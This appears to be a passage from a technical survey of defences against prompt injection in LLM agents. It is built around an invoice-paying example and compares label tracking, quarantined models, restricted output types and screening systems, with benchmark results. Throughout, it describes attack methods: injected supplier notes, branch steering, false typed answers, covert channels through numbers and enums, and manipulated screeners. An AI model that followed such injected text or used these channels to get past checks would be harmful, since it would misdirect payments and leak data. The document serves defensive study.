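Agent Framework makes this mistake easy because it treats data from a tool without labels as trusted and public by default. If a developer forgets to label the invoice tool, the supplier's note goes straight into the planner's context, and neither policy blocks what follows. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled data should be untrusted instead. It probably should be for an agent that makes payments, because someone will notice a refused payment much sooner than a missing label. *APPA* (2026) describes a system for agents with only some of their tools labelled. It handles missing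 labels conservatively, so that they don't let through a call that complete labels would have stopped.

Labelling can fail when it depends on everyone's cooperation, as it did in Ruby, which once had taint checking like Perl's. *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust* (Naruse, 2019) showed that Rack, a common library for web applications, didn't mark the text of incoming web requests as tainted, so the checks had no effect on it. Hardly anyone used the feature, it had caused several vulnerabilities of its own, and Ruby's developers removed it. Agent developers could face the same problem, since one unlabelled tool is enough to let an attacker's text through.

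Labels can also be too coarse. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, but an employee may have pasted an error message from a customer there. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to work out who could read it, although someone might have forwarded it to others. They also suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after an injection classifier has passed it. This would be a poor choice for invoices, because every attack the classifier missed would then be labeled trusted.

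The AgentDojo results avoid most of these difficulties. The benchmark has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a sensible way to test the rest of the system, but it gave FIDES correct labels for every attack it faced. The invoice company would have to work out which fields an outsider can write to, including those that reach the agent indirectly through spreadsheets or old emails.

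Labels can also get lost later. The bug that Choi and colleagues found in CaMeL dropped them when the quarantined model extracted a value, and they can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines agents that each run CaMeL separately. One agent can copy a value from a tool into a plain-language request, and the next agent treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. If an invoice-reading agent asks a payment agent to "pay Northfield at this account", the account number arrives as part of the instruction. The paper's solution is to pass such values as separate labelled variables, which the second agent's planner can't read. An agent's memory also needs to keep labels with the values it saves, or a false account number will have no label when the agent reads it later.

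### Enforcement inside the database

A database is a good place to enforce some of these rules, because it already determines which rows contribute to each result. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) calls this approach Data Flow Control. An administrator writes a policy once, and the database applies it to every agent's queries.

Their prototype, FlowGuard, adds the check to a query before it runs. In one policy, every row has a column that records whether someone has checked the row for malicious text. New rows from users and agents start as unchecked. FlowGuard applies the join rule to rows by dropping any result that depends on an unchecked row, so it drops the sum of ten invoice amounts if one of the invoices is unchecked.

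FlowGuard can also control how a record changes. One example policy lets a user's status change only from "created" to "verified", and Summers and colleagues suggest similar policies for paying invoices. If an invoice could become "paid" only from "approved", the database would reject a second attempt to mark it as paid. The company would have to mark the invoice as paid before sending the money, because otherwise the second payment would go out before the database rejected the change.

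The checks appear to add little overhead. In an early test of one simple policy on standard business queries, most took about as long as they did without the policy. Systems that recorded the full origin of every result added at least ten times as much overhead as the checks did.

The labels are less precise than those in FIDES because each row has only one label for all its fields, so an invoice's trusted supplier name would disappear along with its unchecked note. The prototype also examines one query at a time and covers only the database. Once the agent has read a row, the agent's own software has to track where that data goes.

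## Letting only restricted types reach the planner

FIDES and CaMeL protect the planner by keeping untrusted text away from it, but some tasks depend on what that text contains. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay overdue invoices today and schedule the rest, and the due date appears only in the supplier's PDF. The planner needs information from the PDF to choose between the two actions, but if it reads the PDF itself, an injection can reach it.

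Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent, because no single sequence of tool calls is right for every possible document. By their count, only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data dependent, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks are. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested complete isolation by asking an agent to fix 232 software bugs without reading the bug reports or receiving any information from a model that had read them. It fixed none, while an ordinary agent using the same underlying model fixed 61.2%.

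### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller stores both the email and the quarantined model's summary in variables. The privileged model uses only the variables' names, and the controller shows the summary to the user. FIDES's hidden variables come from this design.

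Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker's text in the summary might also persuade the user who reads it to do something harmful.

But Willison allowed one exception to the isolation. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, code can check that the output is one of those categories before passing it to the privileged model. Later designs build on that exception.

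### Types that can't hold a sentence

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extend the exception to four data types. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and may return only these types to the planner:

| Type | Permitted values | Possible use for an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | Whole numbers | Days until payment is due |
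| Floating-point number | Decimal numbers | Discount for early payment |
| Boolean | True or false | Whether the invoice is overdue |
| Enum | Strings that the designer has vetted | "invoice", "credit note" or "reminder" |

The model can return several fields at once, including short arrays of these types. It can also put free text into variables that the planner can't read, as in Willison's design. Constrained decoding keeps the answer within the schema. The argument for safety is that an injected command needs free text, which none of these types can hold.

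An enum protects the planner only if the designer writes the list of values in advance and checks that every value is harmless to the planner. If the quarantined model could write its own list, a supplier's text could cause the model to add an instruction and then select it. The answer would be a valid enum value, and the planner would read the instruction.

Arrays need a length limit because many small values can together carry a message. Numbers can stand for letters, and a long list of harmless words can form a sentence that nobody vetted. Jacob and colleagues cap array length to prevent "decoding attacks", in which the planner recovers the hidden text.

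A single number needs a limit for the same reason. Jacob and colleagues define an integer as any whole number, but a 300-digit integer can hold nearly 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. A planner would probably not decode such a number by itself, but setting a minimum and maximum in the schema rules this out with almost no effort.

### Three case studies

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary version and a defended version of three agents, all with tasks that depend on untrusted text.

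The shopping agent searches a simulated store of about 1.2 million products for one that matches the user's instruction. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attack was a review that told the agent to leave the page and buy something else. The researchers ran 500 instructions five times each and counted an instruction as completed if the agent earned the full reward in three of the five runs.

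The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The researchers generated calendars for 200 fictional people and formed 100 pairs, each with a user and a recipient. The quarantined model reads the recipient's emails and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from the week's fixed time slots. The attack was an email asking for the user's whole calendar. Every calendar event contained a marker word, and an attack counted as successful if that word appeared in an email from the user's agent.

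The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark based on public code projects. Its defended version has four steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores the code. It returns a bug category from a list of about fifty, the expected difficulty of the fix and a list of suspicious code regions. It identifies each file by its number in a sorted list and each region by its first and last lines.
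2. A planning agent receives this information and a clean copy of the code, then writes three repair plans in ordinary prose.
3. A quarantined judge compares the plans, using the bug report, and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent fixes the bug from the chosen plan and the typed information.

The plans can safely be prose because the agent that wrote them never read the bug report, where the attacker had put a request to create an unrelated file.

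| Agent and test set | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 500 instructions | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar, 100 pairs | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, 180 bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The bug-fixing test best shows how much the defense reduces performance. The defended agent fixed 81 bugs instead of 123, about a third fewer, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to explanations in the reports that the typed fields couldn't carry. They also needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs to find a schema that worked this well. Still, the result is far better than that of Hu and colleagues, who used complete isolation on a similar set of bugs and fixed none.

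The shopping result is weaker evidence that a few numbers can replace text. The simulated store had no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write them. The reward depends on whether the product has the requested attributes and price, so an agent that ignored the reviews might have scored about as well.

The calendar test has a different gap, because it counts only leaks of the marker word. It would miss a recipient who gradually learns when the user is free by repeatedly rejecting the proposed times.

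### Letting the planner choose the question

A fixed schema suits an agent that does one job. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that browse the web, in which the planner chooses its questions as it works. The software replaces the untrusted parts of a page, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The planner picks a placeholder, asks a question about the hidden text and specifies the type of the answer. This can be a date or any of Jacob and colleagues' four types.

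The planner has to give a range for every number and a list of options for every enum. The planner hasn't read the hidden text, so these options come from the trusted side. The quarantined model writes a few sentences of reasoning before its answer, but the software discards this reasoning and passes on the answer only if it has the right type.

Three recent models did about as well with this defence as without it on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, but they cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much to run. Nikolić and colleagues also tried 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a site for hosting code. Four needed free text from an untrusted part of the page, such as a contributor's name, so the agents declared them unsolvable. When the researchers allowed text answers that a user had approved, the agents recovered full utility. The invoice agent would need a similar fallback for a question such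 as "What is the supplier asking us to change?"

In a separate test with 12 attacker goals, injections succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against the masked one. But the guarantee depends on finding every untrusted part of the page. When the researchers deliberately left one such part visible, 6% of the attacks succeeded.

### Ordering types by capacity

FIDES can make the type of an answer part of its label. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry:

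Boolean ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A string comes last because its capacity has no fixed limit. A label then has two parts, (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. The join combines each part separately:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

With these labels, a policy can accept a decision that depends on an untrusted Boolean and refuse one that depends on an untrusted string. This is endorsement by capacity, meaning the company treats the Boolean as trusted enough to act on because it can't carry much of an attacker's influence.

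The question "is this invoice overdue?" would go through FIDES as follows:

1. The planner sends the question to the quarantined model, with the hidden invoice as input and a Boolean as the required output.
2. FIDES stores the answer in a variable and labels it as an untrusted Boolean.
3. The planner opens the variable, and its context takes on the same label.
4. If the answer is true, the planner proposes to pay the ordered amount to Northfield's stored account today.
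5. The policy allows the payment, because the only untrusted data behind the decision is a Boolean.

If the planner had sent the query "what should we do about this invoice?" and read a free-text answer, its context would carry the label of an untrusted string, and the policy would block the payment.

Costa and colleagues didn't use constrained outputs in their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. FIDES's results on that benchmark are therefore not evidence for or against endorsement by capacity.

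### False answers of the right type

An attacker can mislead the planner with a false value instead of a command. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined model to return misleading information, but they exclude this from their threat model, arguing that it doesn't change the agent's underlying task. The zeros in their results therefore cover only injected tasks.

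An attacker who controls a single bit can choose between two actions that the planner has prepared, and the harm depends on those actions. A false "yes" to "is this invoice overdue?" gets Northfield its money early, while a false "yes" to "has a manager approved this invoice?" could get an unapproved invoice paid. Both answers are untrusted Booleans, so a policy that checks only the label treats them alike.

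*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this kind of attack "branch steering" because it sends the agent down a valid branch of its plan that suits the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement.

Nikolić and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses by having a model play an attacker who could set every answer from the quarantined model. Most of the attacks it found only stopped the agent from finishing its work, but two were security problems. In one, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the planner, so it asks about each project in turn and acts on the first "yes", which means a false "yes" sends the invitation to the wrong project. The invoice agent could make the same mistake if an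 employee asked it to pay "the toner invoice" and it had to choose among several invoices.

A false answer can also leak a secret. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model read anything, since it can't choose actions. But in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the attacker can make a corrupted answer depend on everything the quarantined model receives, including secrets. If the model reads Northfield's invoice together with the private purchase records, an injection could make the due date it reports depend on whether the approved price is above a certain amount. Northfield would then learn that one bit from the day the money arrived. To prevent this, the company should give the quarantined model only the invoice.

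### How small answers add up

The capacities of separate answers add up, but FIDES's type labels don't show how many answers the planner has read. Joining two Boolean labels gives a Boolean label, so a planner that has read twenty untrusted Booleans has the same label as one that has read only one. A company that relies on endorsement by capacity therefore needs a separate limit on the number of answers.

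Without a limit on questions, a planner could rebuild the hidden text by asking about one letter at a time. Nikolić and colleagues tell their planner not to do this, and their code allows at most five questions about each hidden element and ten options per enum. Five answers with ten options each carry at most 16.6 bits, far too little for a sentence. But a page with 100 comments allows 500 questions, and an integer with a wide range can carry much more than an enum with ten options.

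The total number of bits can also exaggerate the danger. If the agent asks whether each of twenty invoices is overdue, the answers carry up to twenty bits. But if the quarantined model reads each invoice separately and each answer affects only that invoice, a supplier with one invoice controls only one bit. The risk is greater when one document supplies many answers that together determine a single action.

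### Limiting what an answer can decide

The objection about false answers is less serious if the designer limits what each answer can affect. For the overdue question, the company's existing checks in code can set the account and amount and rule out a duplicate payment. The Boolean then determines only whether a valid payment goes out today or later, so a false answer can cost the company at most a little interest or a late fee.

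An enum with a third value, "can't tell", would be better than a Boolean, because the agent could then send unclear invoices to a person. If the purchase order contains the payment terms, code may be able to calculate the due date without a model. The agent should always check the approval system for a manager's approval.

These limits are easier to write for payments than for clicks on a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that the same click action might log in, delete data or open a malicious site. A payment call specifies the recipient and amount, so a policy can check both.

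Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate when the agent has to pick one item from a list, instead of stopping at the first match. Two positive answers are a sign of tampering. If two invoices appear to be "the toner invoice", the agent can ask the employee which one to pay.

When data comes from many authors, taking the median reduces the effect of a single false answer. Suppose eight honest reviews have support scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. If an attacker adds a review with a score of 10, the mean rises from 3.1 to 3.9, but the median stays at 3. Raising the median to 10 would take nine such reviews. The median gives this protection only if the quarantined model reads each review separately, because otherwise an instruction in one review could change the scores of all the others. Nikolić and colleagues also use separate calls and compare this to a pattern in *Design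 Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025).

A median doesn't protect against a seller who can buy enough fake reviews, and the number of reviews doesn't show how many are fake. A median also doesn't help with a single invoice, because one supplier wrote all of it.

The bug-fixing agent shows how much the limits can differ within one system. The judge can be wrong only about which of three plans is best, and an attacker couldn't have written any of them. The list of suspicious code regions gives an attacker more influence. A false report could point the agent to a correct password check and label it a security flaw, and the agent might then weaken the check while trying to fix it. The attack test checked only for the unrelated file, so it didn't measure this risk. A developer would still need to review each fix.

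### Short text hints

*Twin Agent*, which shares some researchers with the type-directed work, replaces the typed fields with short plain-text hints. One agent reads the untrusted data and follows the privileged agent's progress. Before each step, it can send the privileged agent a hint containing only what that agent needs next. For bug fixing, each hint is limited to 100 characters. An injection detector checks each hint, and the privileged agent's prompt includes a warning that hints are untrusted.

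With hints, the agent fixed 62.5% of the 232 bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent. None of the standard attacks succeeded, compared with 97% without a defence. Hints preserved utility much better than the typed version, which lost a third of it, although the two studies used different selections of bugs and different attacks. Hints also avoid the work of designing a schema for every task.

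However, 100 characters are enough for an instruction, so the design has no formal guarantee. Hu and colleagues tested 232 attacks written with knowledge of the defence, and 11 succeeded (4.7%). These attacks were unreliable, as none of the 11 succeeded again in five more runs each, but an attacker can usually try more than once. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, with hints of up to 200 characters, about one in 144 standard attacks succeeded (0.7%).

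That risk may be acceptable for bug fixes that a developer reviews before use. Restricted types are safer for payments, because the company can work out in advance the worst a false answer could do.

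## What label tracking misses inside a language model, and what it costs

Restricted types suit an agent that needs a few known facts from an invoice. If the agent has to read the supplier's note in full, the company needs to know how far the note affects everything the agent does next. In ordinary code, the program itself gives the answer:

```python
total = unit_price * quantity
greeting = "Dear " + contact_name
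```

If the supplier wrote the contact name, only the greeting becomes untrusted, because an interpreter tracks which values depend on the name and the total doesn't. A language model doesn't record which inputs affected each part of its output, so FIDES gives each response the labels of everything the model read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through language models an open problem, so for now this cautious rule is the only safe one.

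### How one note blocks every payment

Under this rule, labels spread to decisions that the labelled data never affected. Researchers call this over-tainting, or label creep. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay three invoices, and its planner has none of FIDES's hidden variables, so it reads everything directly:

| What the planner reads, in order | Label of the conversation afterwards | Payment |
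|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | None yet |
| Harbour Freight's ordered amount and stored account | Trusted | Goes through |
| Northfield's note about paper and toner | Untrusted | None yet |
| Northfield's ordered amount and stored account | Untrusted | Blocked |
| Ilex Cleaning's ordered amount and stored account | Untrusted | Blocked |

The payment to Ilex Cleaning is unrelated to Northfield's note, and its amount and account come from the company's own records. But the planner chose the call after reading the note, so label tracking marks the whole call as untrusted and the policy blocks it, even if the note was harmless.

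*APPA* proves that reading more data, even trusted data, cannot clear such a block, because each join either leaves a label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. The list of permitted readers can likewise only shrink. If a conversation starts with five permitted readers and two levels of trust, its label can tighten at most six times before nobody may read the output and nothing in it is trusted.

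The company could have a person approve every blocked payment. But people who approve harmless payments all day tend to stop checking them.

### Explicit secrecy and what a payment reveals

FIDES avoids much of this over-tainting by hiding data in variables, but its formal guarantee has a gap. Suppose a manager's approvals are confidential, and an employee asks the agent to pay Northfield only if the manager has approved the invoice:

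```python
if manager_approved:
    pay("northfield_paper", 248000, stored_account)
```

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the company's data that look the same to an outsider, written d₁ ∼ d₂. Let g describe what one particular sequence of steps does to the data. Explicit secrecy requires, for every sequence the agent takes, that

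d₁ ∼ d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) ∼ g(d₂)

In the example, g makes a payment of 2,480 to Northfield. If g ran on data in which the manager had refused approval, the outsider would still see a payment of 2,480, because neither the amount nor the account depends on the approval. The sequence therefore satisfies explicit secrecy. It would violate explicit secrecy if the payment tool copied the manager's comments from the approval record into the payment reference, because different comments would produce different references.

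However, the agent would not have taken this sequence if the manager had refused. Explicit secrecy compares the results of one fixed sequence and does not account for what the choice of sequence reveals. If Northfield knows that the agent pays only approved invoices, it can infer from the payment that the manager approved, which is an implicit flow of one bit.

Non-interference is a stronger property that covers such flows. It compares complete runs, including the agent's choices:

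d₁ ∼ d₂ ⟹ run(d₁) ∼ run(d₂)

The example fails this test, because one run ends with a payment and the other doesn't.

One way to catch the problem is to label the choice itself. In SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, a verifier checks the agent's plan before it runs. Inside an "if" block, every step takes on the label of the condition:

label(step) = label(condition) ⊔ label(inputs)

The payment in the example would then carry the approval's confidential label. If the payment tool's policy accepts only data that Northfield may read, the verifier rejects the plan, which keeps the approval secret but leaves Northfield unpaid.

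Full non-interference would cause this problem constantly. Costa and colleagues explain that it would effectively bar an agent from using any tool that may write public data after any tool that may read confidential data. The invoice agent couldn't pay a supplier after checking a private purchase order, and an office assistant couldn't propose a meeting time after reading its user's calendar. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, as did the designers of earlier systems such as TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones.

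A company can also make a narrow exception to the stricter rule. It could declassify its approval of a supplier's invoice, since the supplier will learn of it anyway when the money arrives. It shouldn't declassify a confidential plan to drop the supplier, even if that plan affects when the company pays.

Costa and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but deployed models often don't. *The LLMbda Calculus* guarantees a form of non-interference that allows for randomness, but the guarantee is "termination-insensitive", meaning it doesn't count what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. If a refused call stops the invoice agent halfway through a batch, the suppliers who haven't been paid may be able to infer something.

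### Dropping the inputs that didn't matter

Much of an agent's conversation doesn't affect its next step. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping only the labels of the inputs that influence a response. According to Costa and colleagues, the method finds the influential messages and then generates the response again from those messages alone. For the payment to Ilex Cleaning, the model would produce the same call without Northfield's note, so the system could leave the note out and label the call as trusted.

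This is safe because the model generates the response again without receiving the note, so the new response can't repeat or obey it. If the analysis wrongly leaves out something important, the response may be worse, but it won't contain untrusted text under a trusted label.

Searching for influential inputs takes a lot of computation. According to *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the simplest version tries every combination of inputs, so ten documents could require 1,024 trials. A faster version groups inputs by label, but it still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical system with four to six security levels. The paper adds that the method labels only the model's response and doesn't specify how labels carry over to tool calls.

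Their own system, also called RTBAS, replaces the search with a single screening step:

1. Code divides the conversation into regions, each with a label.
2. A screener picks the regions that matter for the next step.
3. Code joins the labels of those regions.
4. Code redacts every region whose label is more restrictive than the result.
5. The agent's model chooses a tool call from what remains.
6. If the joined label breaks the tool's policy, the system asks the user before running the call.

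When the agent is about to pay Ilex Cleaning, the screener should pick the request, the amount and the account. All three are trusted, so the code redacts Northfield's note and the payment goes ahead. If the agent needs Northfield's note to decide about Northfield's invoice, the joined label is untrusted and the user has to confirm the payment. Because the code redacts by label, the notes from every other supplier then stay in the conversation too.

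Zhong and colleagues tested two screeners. One is a judging model that identifies which marked regions are relevant. The other uses attention scores from a small open model, which measure how strongly each part of the model's output depends on each part of its input. Using these scores, a small neural network classified 81% of test examples correctly.

They argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because the agent's model never reads the redacted text. This is true of the content of a call, but the screener itself reads the whole conversation, so an attacker's text can influence what it redacts. Suppose a supplier's message warns that the invoice is in dispute, but also contains text that causes the screener to treat the message as irrelevant. The agent might then pay the invoice without reading the warning or asking anyone. With four possible labels, the screener's choice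 carries at most two bits per step, but the final label doesn't record this influence.

On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies. In one further case, the injection was in text labeled as trusted, so the system didn't track it. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the judging model and 7.4% with the attention screener. The loss was much worse in the Slack setting, where the agents completed only 22% and 33% of tasks, respectively. In this test RTBAS refused suspicious calls instead of asking a user, so a real deployment might complete more tasks. Zhong and colleagues trained the attention screener on 40 cases from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage.

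Both screeners roughly doubled the cost of a banking task, from 1.5 cents to about 3, and the time from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7.

To test for accidental leaks, Zhong and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking. A system that asks before every tool call asked unnecessarily in 11 tasks. The judging model did so in three and the attention screener in six, but each also failed to ask in four cases where it should have. (The paper's text swaps the definitions of these two errors, but its results make sense only with the definitions used here.) Failing to ask would usually spoil the task rather than leak data, because the system redacts private information that it hasn't asked about.

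The screeners were less accurate at identifying exactly which kinds of private data a call used. The judging model was correct about 70% of the time and the attention screener 57.3%. Assuming that every call uses every secret was correct 56.7% of the time, so the attention screener was only 0.6 percentage points better.

*GIF* (2026) proposes a finer measure. It calculates how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in a passage, then converts the result into a limit on how many bits of information flow from the passage to the output. A theorem connects this score to the actual flow, and a passage with no flow can lose its label. This is stronger evidence than a judging model's opinion, but the theorem is local, so it may not cover a completely different passage an attacker could have written instead. The calculation also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that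 rent a model usually don't have.

### NeuroTaint's search for influence in the logs

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's logs after the agent has finished its work. The company specifies which tools return untrusted data and which take sensitive actions. NeuroTaint then looks for three kinds of connection between the two groups.

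NeuroTaint checks whether an action repeats or paraphrases text from an untrusted source. It adds a unique marker to each tool output and searches for that marker in later actions. It also looks for shared text and compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It repeats the comparison on small pieces of the source to find short instructions in long documents.

Text can influence an agent's action without being copied into it. For example, a supplier's note might persuade the agent to put a competitor's invoice on hold. To check for this influence, NeuroTaint replaces the note with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have put the invoice on hold.

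When an agent saves data to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source's label with it and restores the label when a later session retrieves the data. NeuroTaint can therefore trace a payment on Thursday to an invoice the agent saved on Monday.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. They built half of the scenarios so that untrusted data would affect a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 connections and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. It found 37 of the 40 connections that required the causal check. Ten of its 13 misses involved meaning that had weakened through repeated rewording or storage in memory.

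Their version of FIDES found only 108 of the 200 connections and raised 106 false alarms. False alarms are expected from over-tainting, but the misses are odd, because a system that gives every output all the labels of its input should flag nearly every sensitive action that follows an untrusted source. This version flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Cai and colleagues may not have connected it properly to those frameworks, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

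There are other reasons to doubt the size of NeuroTaint's lead. On two public benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two systems scored almost the same, although those benchmarks label unsafe actions, not information flows. Cai and colleagues also set a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies". If these policies are the scenarios without a connection, the threshold gave NeuroTaint information about the right answer.

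The method also works poorly on structured data. An integer or an enum has no room for a marker, and an account number has no meaning for an embedding to capture. The test for shared text divides the length of the overlap by the length of the shorter text and counts 0.15 or above as a match. By that formula, the amount 248000 would match any invoice that shared a single digit with it, since one sixth is about 0.17. The software may have extra conditions that prevent this, but recording the source field directly would be better for amounts and account numbers.

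NeuroTaint's verdicts are estimates, and they come too late to stop a payment. The causal check relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, and that model also supplies the confidence score. Recall fell to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger model refusing some attacks before they reached a sensitive action. The benchmark still counts those attacks as missed connections.

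An influence is also not necessarily harmful. Northfield's note asks the agent to quote order 7731, so it should influence the payment reference. But *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Someone therefore still has to review the influences NeuroTaint finds.

### Disposable branches in APPA

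APPA keeps the strict join rule but gives the agent ways to continue after a block. Its main tool is a disposable branch:

1. Before the agent reads an untrusted invoice, it creates a branch with a copy of the conversation and its current label.
2. The agent fixes a schema for the answer, such as a number of days from 0 to 90 and a Boolean for whether the invoice is in dispute.
3. The branch reads the invoice, and only the branch's label becomes untrusted.
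4. Code checks the branch's answer against the schema and discards the rest of the branch's conversation.
5. The main conversation receives the answer and continues.

The schema can't include free text. Unlike a quarantined model, the branch can call tools, subject to its own label. If the agent discards the branch, any changes the branch made outside the conversation remain. For example, if the branch emailed a supplier, the supplier still has the email.

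The theorem about branches guarantees that reading in a branch doesn't change the main conversation's label. But the branch's answer is still untrusted, and accepting it would make the main conversation untrusted too, unless the company has decided in advance to trust answers in this format. Even then, the answer can be false, as with any restricted type.

APPA also lets a person or a rule approve one exact call, such as a payment of 2,480 to Northfield's stored account, without changing the conversation's label. If the agent then changes the amount, it needs a new approval. Another option is for trusted code to remove confidential details from a document before the agent sends it.

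The system checks each call before and after it runs. The first check accounts for the data that the tool will read. If it used only the agent's existing label, a tool that fetches a confidential document and emails it in one step would send the email before the system detected the confidential data.

Most of the 6,600 test episodes in *APPA* were for comparison systems. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes with APPA's protection on. Zero successes in 1,320 independent episodes would put the true attack success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. These episodes repeat only 44 tasks, so the uncertainty is larger.

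Twenty of those tasks form Bench-Corp, a benchmark that APPA's developers designed alongside the system to test its features. APPA completed 88% to 90% of them, depending on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without suggestions for getting past a block. Attacks still never succeeded, so these features help the agent finish its work but aren't needed to block attacks. Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks, but APPA's developers hadn't given FIDES rules for several things that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and documents that the agent may send only once.

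The other 24 tasks come from AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and are a fairer test. APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of them, again with no successful attacks. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts, the simpler FIDES configuration completed 72.5% of the tasks, compared with 64.2% for APPA, but 0.8% of attacks succeeded. When the prompts encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions, 30% of attacks succeeded against that configuration and none succeeded against APPA.

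The developers left out AgentDojo because GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of its injections in 160 episodes without a defence. That is a good reason to leave out AgentDojo's basic attacks, but not the whole benchmark. In the PACE study, a stronger type of attack on AgentDojo succeeded every time against the same model, also without a defence.

### Checking typed programs before they run

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write each step as a program in Haskell, a language with a strict type system. A type checker examines the program before it runs. If the program breaks a rule, the model receives the error message and tries again.

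In one of their examples, an agent compiles a list of academic references, and every entry must come from a trusted database. The same method would work for bank accounts. The company could give the agent a library with these two functions:

```haskell
storedAccount :: Supplier -> Payments Account
pay           :: Supplier -> Cents -> Account -> Payments ()
```

The first function looks up a supplier's account in the company's database, and the second makes a payment. A program can get a value of type `Account` only from the first function, because the library hides every other way of creating one. If the program tries to pay an account number from an invoice, it fails the type check, because that number is only text. The type `Payments` also limits the program to the library's operations, so the program can't open a network connection or delete a file.

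Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agents, if code checks every generated program before it runs. The guarantee also covers any further agents a program starts. In their test on academic references, none of the 925 references from the typed agent had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent.

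Types can't settle every information-flow question in advance, so the system uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs. The type checker checks that the program uses LIO's operations, and LIO stops it with an error if it tries to send data somewhere its label doesn't allow. When a program reads untrusted data, the label of the whole computation changes, so later actions are restricted even if they don't copy that data. A program can keep its own label unchanged by reading the data in a separate computation, much as APPA does with a branch.

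Zhou and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four recent models. With its policies on, it completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. Without policies, it completed 14 to 18. The system took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model repeatedly as new data arrives.

The standard attacks all failed without policies, so they could not test the defence. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worse case by giving only the attacker's text to the part of the agent that reads data, so that it would treat the text as its task. Without policies, 16% to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring code counted 29 runs across the four models as successful attacks, but a manual review found that the agent had only visited a harmless web address.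 In this test, the agents completed 67% to 76% of their tasks without policies and 40% to 48% with them.

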